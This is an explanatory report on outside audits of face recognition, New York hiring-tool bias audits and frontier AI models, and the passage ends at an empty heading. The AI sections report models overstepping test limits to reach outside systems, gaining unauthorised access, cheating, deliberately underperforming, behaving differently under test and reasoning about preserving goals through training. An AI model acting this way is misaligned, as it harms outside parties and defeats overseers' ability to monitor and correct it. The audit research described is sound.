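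The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software for many years. Vendors send it working software without the source code, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendors have never seen. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. For many algorithms, false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for one, were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. The rates were often highest for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa.

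Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so large gaps were not inevitable. Many algorithms from China also had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. NIST still accepts new submissions to its test and publishes error rates for different groups, so buyers can compare products tested on the same photographs.

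This testing avoids several problems with one-off audits, because vendors cannot pick a lenient reviewer, the test photographs stay secret, and every participant's results are public. But taking part is voluntary, and Amazon did not submit software for the 2019 report. The version a vendor submits may also differ from the one it sells.

### When outcome data can replace the vendor's help

In all three fields, reviewers found serious faults without seeing code or weights, because they had the right answers from a source the vendor did not control. The lender would know who repaid, the hospital knew who had sepsis, and the researchers knew who was in each photograph. With enough of these answers, a reviewer can measure how often a model is wrong and for whom.

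Buyers and outside researchers could not always discover the cause of a model's errors. Michigan's researchers learned about the role of antibiotics in Epic's model because Epic disclosed some of the model's details to its customers. Checking a model's outputs against the right answers also does not work when nobody records those answers, as with rejected loan applicants, or when they will not be known for decades, as with climate forecasts. For a chatbot that gives legal advice, someone would first have to decide what counts as a right answer.

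Outcome data also makes it easier to judge the reviewer. Other hospitals repeated the Michigan test on their own patients and got broadly similar results for the first version, which is strong evidence that the original team had done competent work. A bank validator may be just as skilled, but the evidence stays in the bank's files. Even published tests don't show how often reviewers catch faults. Teams that find nothing have less reason to publish, so nobody knows how many others examined the same products and missed the faults.

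Publishing their findings gave outsiders influence they otherwise lacked, but the effect depended on the customers. A company that sells face analysis online can replace the model for everyone at once, and faces embarrassment if a rival does so first. A hospital has built its patient records around one supplier and cannot easily switch. In banking, a validator who finds a fault in a widely used credit model normally tells only their employer, so every other customer has to find it independently.

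### Rare failures and silent updates

Rare failures are hard to detect from outcome data. If a reviewer checks *n* cases and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, because a rate that high would produce no failures in the sample about 5% of the time. In the first audit, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on roughly 385 photographs of lighter-skinned men, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.8%. A bank would need about 300,000 cases without a wrongly frozen account to show that its fraud model makes this mistake less than once in 100,000 cases. If a failure occurs only in a financial crisis, data from calm years will not contain it.

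Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose sharply at those hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, and stresses the need to watch for such jumps. A validation from the previous year would not have warned the hospitals about this rise.

According to Dutta and colleagues, the first version of Epic's model had fixed coefficients, so tests from 2018 and 2019 still described the product that hospitals were using years later. Vendors of online services, however, can replace a model overnight. A buyer of a credit model can check for this by submitting the same hundred invented applications every week. An unchanged model should return exactly the same scores, so any difference means the vendor has updated it. To learn whether the update matters, the buyer has to wait for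 new outcomes, and a loan may take a year or more to go bad. After Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their services, tests of the earlier versions no longer described what customers were using.

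## Legally required bias audits of hiring software

The hospitals and researchers who tested commercial models did so voluntarily. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires yearly independent bias audits of some hiring software. It was the first law anywhere to mandate such audits of commercial algorithms.

### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. A tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation and the employer relies heavily on the result. Under the city's rule, an employer relies heavily on the result if it considers nothing else, gives the result more weight than any other criterion,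 or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight and three other criteria 20% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives all four criteria 25% each and does not need one, although a biased score could harm its applicants too.

The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. It cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise auditors couldn't charge for their work. These restrictions at least partly address the auditor's incentives, but the rule sets no test of skill, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

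The employer must publish a summary of the audit results on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how the groups fared. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it uses such a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a different city agency handles complaints under them.

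### The impact ratio

The auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 200 men apply and the program selects 60, their selection rate is 30%. If 200 women apply and it selects 40, theirs is 20%. The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, and for men it is 1. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York's law requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum.

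Many programs score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Researchers at Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits, warned that this measure cannot reliably detect bias (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023, in *Local Law 144*). Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

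### What the ratio leaves out

A program that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for any large group, so the ratio doesn't measure whether the program can identify good employees. A low ratio also doesn't prove that the program is at fault, because the applicants in one group may have had less relevant experience. To settle either question, an auditor would have to examine what the program measures and whether that matters for the job, which the law doesn't require. The law also leaves out age and disability.

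In a small group, one applicant's score can also change the impact ratio substantially. In the city's own worked example, a program scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Five of the eight Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.97. If only four had, the ratio would have been about 0.78. Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but for the smallest groups the published summary may then give only the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for omitting the ratio.

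Many applicants decline to state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many, but leaves them out of the calculation. If a program selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the auditor reports those 50 but calculates selection rates only for the men and women, 50% and 45%.

| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
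|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the required calculation | 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 30% | 0.60 |
| All women, all selected | 63% | 1.27 |

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tested published results by calculating how much unidentified applicants could change them. If a program selected *s* of the *a* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Where audits disclosed the number of unidentified people, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns all the unidentified applicants to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which still casts doubt on many reassuring figures.

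An employer can publish an audit based on pooled records from several companies that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standard. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and such scores will show little bias even if the hiring software is biased.

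### Few audits, and mostly favourable ones

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or may have decided that it doesn't rely on the tool heavily enough to be covered. It may also have hidden the report somewhere the students did not look. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders have no way to check whether it did, so Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied but not those that failed to, a situation they call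 "null compliance."

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, don't meet that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though this may have been because it had stopped using the tool.

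Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In theory, clean reports are uninformative if employers hide the bad ones.

The later collection by Gerchick and colleagues looks less favourable. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies conflict less than it seems, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and is counted in the 53% if just one is below 0.8. Compliance was still patchy. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

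### Auditors' accounts of the work

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including many who carried out these audits. The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors withheld them as confidential. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial or third party" and said their own firm had to be aggressive to get what it needed. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

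Some clients responded to a poor result by insisting that they must have sent the wrong data. One had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half female. The city forbids auditors to guess at sex or race, but interviewees said that some auditors still inferred them from people's names. One auditor said it would be easy to choose rows of data that gave "stellar results", though the firm would not do so. Readers of a published summary would be unlikely to notice that the data had been selected this way.

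The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some also advised the clients they audited on how to fix problems, and one argued that working closely with a client led to better data and a better audit. Others thought that auditors should never advise the clients they assess, as in financial auditing. Two said that general consulting on responsible AI paid better than the audits. An auditor that hopes to sell consulting to a client has a reason to keep that client happy, and the city's rule does not clearly prevent auditors from selling it.

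### The city's checks, and a second look by the state

Applicants can complain to the city, but they rarely know that a program has screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

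State auditors rechecked 32 companies that city staff had already reviewed. The city had found one problem, while the state found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had received only two complaints, and only three of the state's twelve test calls about the law reached the right place. A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble identifying violations where employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

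The 17 instances are not proven violations, for the reasons Wright and colleagues give. The gap is still striking, because checking whether a company has posted the required figures is far easier than finding a fault in a model. It also shows the value of re-checking a reviewer's work, since without the state's review, one problem among 32 companies would have suggested good compliance.

The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.) In 2026 the department also got more money, more staff, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior federal consumer-protection official. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale,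 lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, but most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*).

Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not make the required calculation more thorough. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

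### Two audits that vendors chose to have

HireVue and pymetrics, which both sell hiring software, commissioned outside audits before New York passed its law. Pymetrics, which scored applicants on computer games, invited computer scientists from Northeastern University to examine its software, and they published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). The team read the source code and checked whether the company correctly applied the four-fifths rule to each model before releasing it, and whether anyone could get around that check. They concluded that the safeguards worked as pymetrics said, but they did not examine whether game scores predicted job performance.

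Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and half of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The Northeastern researchers defended their independence by saying that the payment did not depend on the result and that they were free to publish what they found. Those terms remove the most obvious incentive to please a client, but they still let pymetrics choose a test it had good reason to think it would pass.

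HireVue, known for its video interviews, hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its assessments. In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined one use, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, read the report and objected that it could not support so broad a claim. ORCAA argues that an algorithm can be judged only in a particular use, because the people it might fail differ from one use to another. This is a good argument for auditing one product at a time, but it also counts against HireVue's broad claim about its assessments.

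The pymetrics audit gives an outsider far more evidence about the reviewers than the other does. Other experts can read what the team tested and look for gaps, which is difficult when most people see only the vendor's summary. A typical New York audit report is mostly tables of rates and ratios.

### Weak evidence of competence

Producing those tables takes little skill. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate the process. An auditor can do every required calculation correctly without asking why a program gives women lower scores, whether it predicts job performance or what happens at the employer's actual cut-off.

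Mistakes in the audits are more revealing. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Most of these came from different views about which groups to include in the comparison, so not all are simple errors. But in some reports, a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even where the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers never found a published "fail" from that firm.

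Auditors can do more than calculate the required ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who carry out these audits, adds an assessment of risks and of how the company governs its tool. But an employer that needs only the ratios has little reason to pay for more, so a firm that offers a deeper audit may lose the work to one that charges less to calculate the ratios alone.

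The law's defenders reply that a modest start is better than none. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do good by making employers measure outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though nobody knows whether the people now doing the screening are any fairer.

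A standard figure should also let employers compare products. If one program's lowest ratio is 0.95 and another's is 0.70, an employer can ask the second vendor why. The comparison is unreliable for now because the two figures may come from different kinds of applicants, jobs and mixtures of pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits in a common format, with details of how auditors gathered and combined the data. A fairer comparison would run competing programs on the same applications, as NIST runs face recognition programs on the same photographs.

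## Published outside reviews of the most capable AI models

A New York bias audit gives the public little more than rates and ratios, which reveal almost nothing about the auditor's judgement. Some reviews of the most capable general-purpose models reveal much more, because the reviewer lists its objections, describes what the developer let it see and records how the developer responded.

### METR and the first sabotage report

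In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by undermining safety research or leaving hidden weaknesses in code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the company's models at the time. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that tests highly capable models.

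METR worked on its review for about ten weeks. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which METR's conclusions would depend.

One assumption concerned the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

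This comes close to meeting the bank supervisors' definition of effective challenge. METR knew enough to ask the question, pressed for a better answer and got the report changed. It had also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and the company suggested steps toward doing so for future models.

METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, in case those answers were misleading, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify the company's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown.

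An earlier draft of the review raised six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version raises three significant and nine minor ones. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main remaining objection was that a model might follow bad goals almost by instinct, without writing about them. METR also thought that Anthropic gave too much weight to experiments such as the hidden-objective game. It was not surprised that auditors with access to the training data had caught such broad and easily triggered behaviour, and thought this showed little about whether they would catch something rarer.

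### A survey of sixteen employees

METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, over three weeks in February and March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the overall conclusion but raised two main objections. First, Anthropic had not examined in enough depth the possibility that a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Second, Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

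Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted them all as answering no.

METR examined the survey more closely in a second review, which took about seven weeks and covered a different document, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so people who saw a 40% chance and a 0.1% chance would have given the same answer. The form also described the abilities as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring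 answers. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It still accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey.

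These objections are good evidence of METR's competence, because anyone who knows a little about surveys can check the reasoning. For each document, METR also published one review of Anthropic's original version and another of the revised version. The revisions to the sabotage report led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR kept both main objections and remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

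Anthropic had the right to veto both reviews and did not use it. It also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. This is a partial defence against opinion shopping, because people would have noticed if either review had never appeared.

### Risks the reviewers did not see

METR's agreement covered only the parts of the February report it had examined, which did not include the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later found that it had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, on which its filters against biological weapons were switched off. Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader who assumed METR had reviewed the whole report would have been falsely reassured.

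METR had also said that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In August 2026, while assembling test records to share with METR, Anthropic found a batch that its own search for incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the batch included a January test, supposedly run without an internet connection, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system.

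The incident happened in testing, not in public use, so METR's statement was accurate. But it shows that a lack of known incidents is little reassurance when nobody has searched thoroughly. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no other case as serious. Here, preparing evidence for an outside reviewer uncovered a problem before the reviewer had read anything.

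### Closer access, heavier redaction

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

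The most important result so far concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to prompt precautions before the danger arrives, so the disagreement matters even though both sides thought the current risk was low.

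Access to the private version of the August report also let METR make a criticism that no outsider limited to the published version could have made. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two, but privately thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

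But the public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR had much less access for the spring reviews, but they are better evidence of its skill because readers can see the reasoning.

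Other METR work from the same autumn was much shallower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested the model through queries and got some further information from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could edit METR's summary and published it in its own document about the model, though METR approved the final text. Readers could not tell from METR's name alone how much these reviews differed in depth.

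### Advice before a release that nobody could reverse

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with weights that anyone could download. OpenAI acknowledges that after such a release it cannot add safeguards or withdraw access if someone retrains a model to cause harm. It therefore retrained a copy itself to estimate the worst case and asked METR and other outsiders to comment on its methods.

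METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR concentrated on the result most likely to change how OpenAI classified a new model, with several recommendations about ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, but not ProtocolQA, so a new model's score there could determine whether OpenAI classed it as highly capable in biology.

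One rejected recommendation may matter more than all the accepted ones, so the count of nine out of 17 doesn't show how much influence METR had. OpenAI also ran the experiments itself. Still, the reviewers gave their advice while it could affect an irreversible decision, and OpenAI published its reasons, so other experts can judge whether the refusals were sensible.

### Government tests

The US and UK government institutes mostly test what models can do and how well their safeguards work, and spend less time on developers' written arguments. In late 2024 they published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and warned that their time and resources had been limited.

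In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed both within one business day. This is the clearest case of a government test leading to a product fix. Disputes about security flaws are easier to settle than most disagreements about risk, because the reviewer can demonstrate the problem and the developer can confirm that the fix works.

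The UK AI Security Institute found a more alarming fault in 2026, partly because of how it had set up its own test. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off and internet access turned on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected people and organisations outside the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published an incident report in August and no longer provides internet access by default in these tests. Anthropic followed with its own investigation in October.

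On 1 December 2026 the institute disclosed another flaw in its methods when it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A set-up error had given the two OpenAI models more initial access to its hardest simulated company network than it intended. Both models broke into the network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending it. The error probably made the task easier, so the perfect record may overstate what the models could do from the intended starting point. Disclosing the error gave readers a reason to trust the institute's other results. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities, so this review did not dispute the developer's view.

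### Apollo Research and a model's written reasoning

In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The lab reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned, unexpectedly and without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

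Apollo needed grey-box access to make this finding. The finding is useful as an early warning, though it does not show that GLM-5.3 has harmful goals. A reviewer asked only to check a developer's list of known risks might never have looked for what Apollo found.

### The reviews side by side

"Unclear" in the table means that there is no firm public answer.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Time | Did it disagree with the developer? | What changed |
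|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one interview | About ten weeks | Agreed on the risk, disputed parts of the argument | Anthropic corrected its account of training |
| METR on gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI's methods for estimating misuse | Unclear | Made 17 recommendations | OpenAI adopted nine |
| US institute on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | The product | Unclear | Found two security flaws | OpenAI fixed both |
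| METR on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers | Three weeks | Agreed on the risk, found some evidence weak | Anthropic's revisions resolved eight issues |
| METR on automated research, February 2026 report | Survey questions and other internal evidence | Seven weeks | Agreed on the risk, judged the evidence inadequate | METR expected one correction |
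| METR on automated research, August 2026 report | Private report and extensive internal data | Unclear | Thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | Unclear |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | Queries, a questionnaire and an interview | Unclear | Gave its own estimate of the model's abilities | Unclear |
| UK institute on Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | The model without its cyber safeguards | 43 runs | Reported unsanctioned actions | The institute changed its set-up and Anthropic investigated |
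| UK institute on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | The models without safeguards | Unclear | Supported OpenAI's rating | Unclear |
| Apollo Research on GLM-5.3, 2026 | The model's written reasoning | Unclear | Reported a behaviour it had not prompted | Unclear |

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they need more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At the third, they assume even less, and at the fourth they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

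The paper describes the first level as the most rigorous practice at the time, and METR's reviews from 2025 and spring 2026 are at that level. METR questioned what Anthropic told it, but most of its evidence came from the company. The government tests and Apollo's study don't fit the scale well, because they measured how models behave rather than auditing a company's safety claims. They provide at most part of what a first-level audit would need.

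METR's autumn assessment comes closest to the second level because METR had far more internal information and studied Anthropic's research, not just one model. But the assessment covered only one kind of risk, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

According to the paper, the two highest levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know that the company had handed over all the relevant records, that the model under review was the one in use, and that the company was not hiding another model. The paper calls for research and pilot projects, including ways for AI to analyse information too sensitive for auditors to see. METR's experience shows how far auditors are from being able to rule out deception. In 2025 it managed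 only one of the interviews it wanted as a check on Anthropic's answers. The overlooked batch of test records also shows that even an honest company may not know what its own files contain.

### From 2025 practice to 2026

Brundage and colleagues described outside assessment at the end of 2025 as mostly short, black-box and one-off, but each of these criticisms is now partly out of date.

Some reviews have become longer. METR spent weeks on each of Anthropic's spring reports and now has staff on site. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it covers only one month. Tests before a release still have to fit the developer's launch schedule.

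Access has improved more, at least for METR. Its 2025 test of GPT-5 already went beyond black-box access, because METR could use AI to search the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The search also uncovered many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In 2026, METR mostly gained outside-the-box access to documents, internal data and staff. This access is uneven. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it left out the risk of sabotage inside the company, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with OpenAI.

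The reviews still mostly describe a single point in time. METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July on 5 November, almost four months later. Its observations about Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September, but it published them on 9 November, after a fuller assessment based on much more information. Reviewers' staff who stay inside a company could follow changes as they happen, but this arrangement is only a few weeks old.

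### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the developers' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). The paper supports outside reviews "in appropriate contexts" but says they should complement internal work, not replace it. It leaves developers to choose when to bring in reviewers and how deep the reviews should go.

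Security is one reason for limits. Every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. The Forum also notes that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test if it relies on systems that the developer cannot share securely. Two incidents at METR lend some support to the concern about theft. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

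Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's autumn assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Withholding that information helps the public somewhat if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous, but it also helps Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

A third argument is that outsiders lack context. The Forum says that internal teams know their systems far better and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. OpenAI adds that a reviewer may underestimate a model by connecting it to the wrong software and tools. Results also depend on scoring. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted attempts that involved cheating, according to eWeek (2026).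 But an internal team would face the same choice and have more reason to prefer the answer that suits the developer. The Forum also concedes that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, including mistakes in the original work.

Secure on-site access answers much of this argument. Reviewers who work on the company's equipment can study sensitive records without taking copies away, and can ask its staff about anything they don't understand. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the review team could see the most sensitive material under strict confidentiality, and point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. However, on-site access does not increase the number of qualified reviewers, and six people at one company are a small start.

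Having outside reviewers check redactions can protect trade secrets without letting a developer hide bad news. METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and reported that publishing them would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much more about that risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage, and should have cited operational security as well as public safety as its reason for removing another. These checks worked well because the redactions were few and had little effect on METR's conclusions.

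They work less well when most of the case is hidden, as it was in the autumn. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of verifying safety claims, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can report that accounts meet a standard without publishing every invoice. Reviewers of AI have no comparable standard, so other experts need to see the evidence to judge whether the reviewers' reasoning is sound.

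### Challenge or participation?

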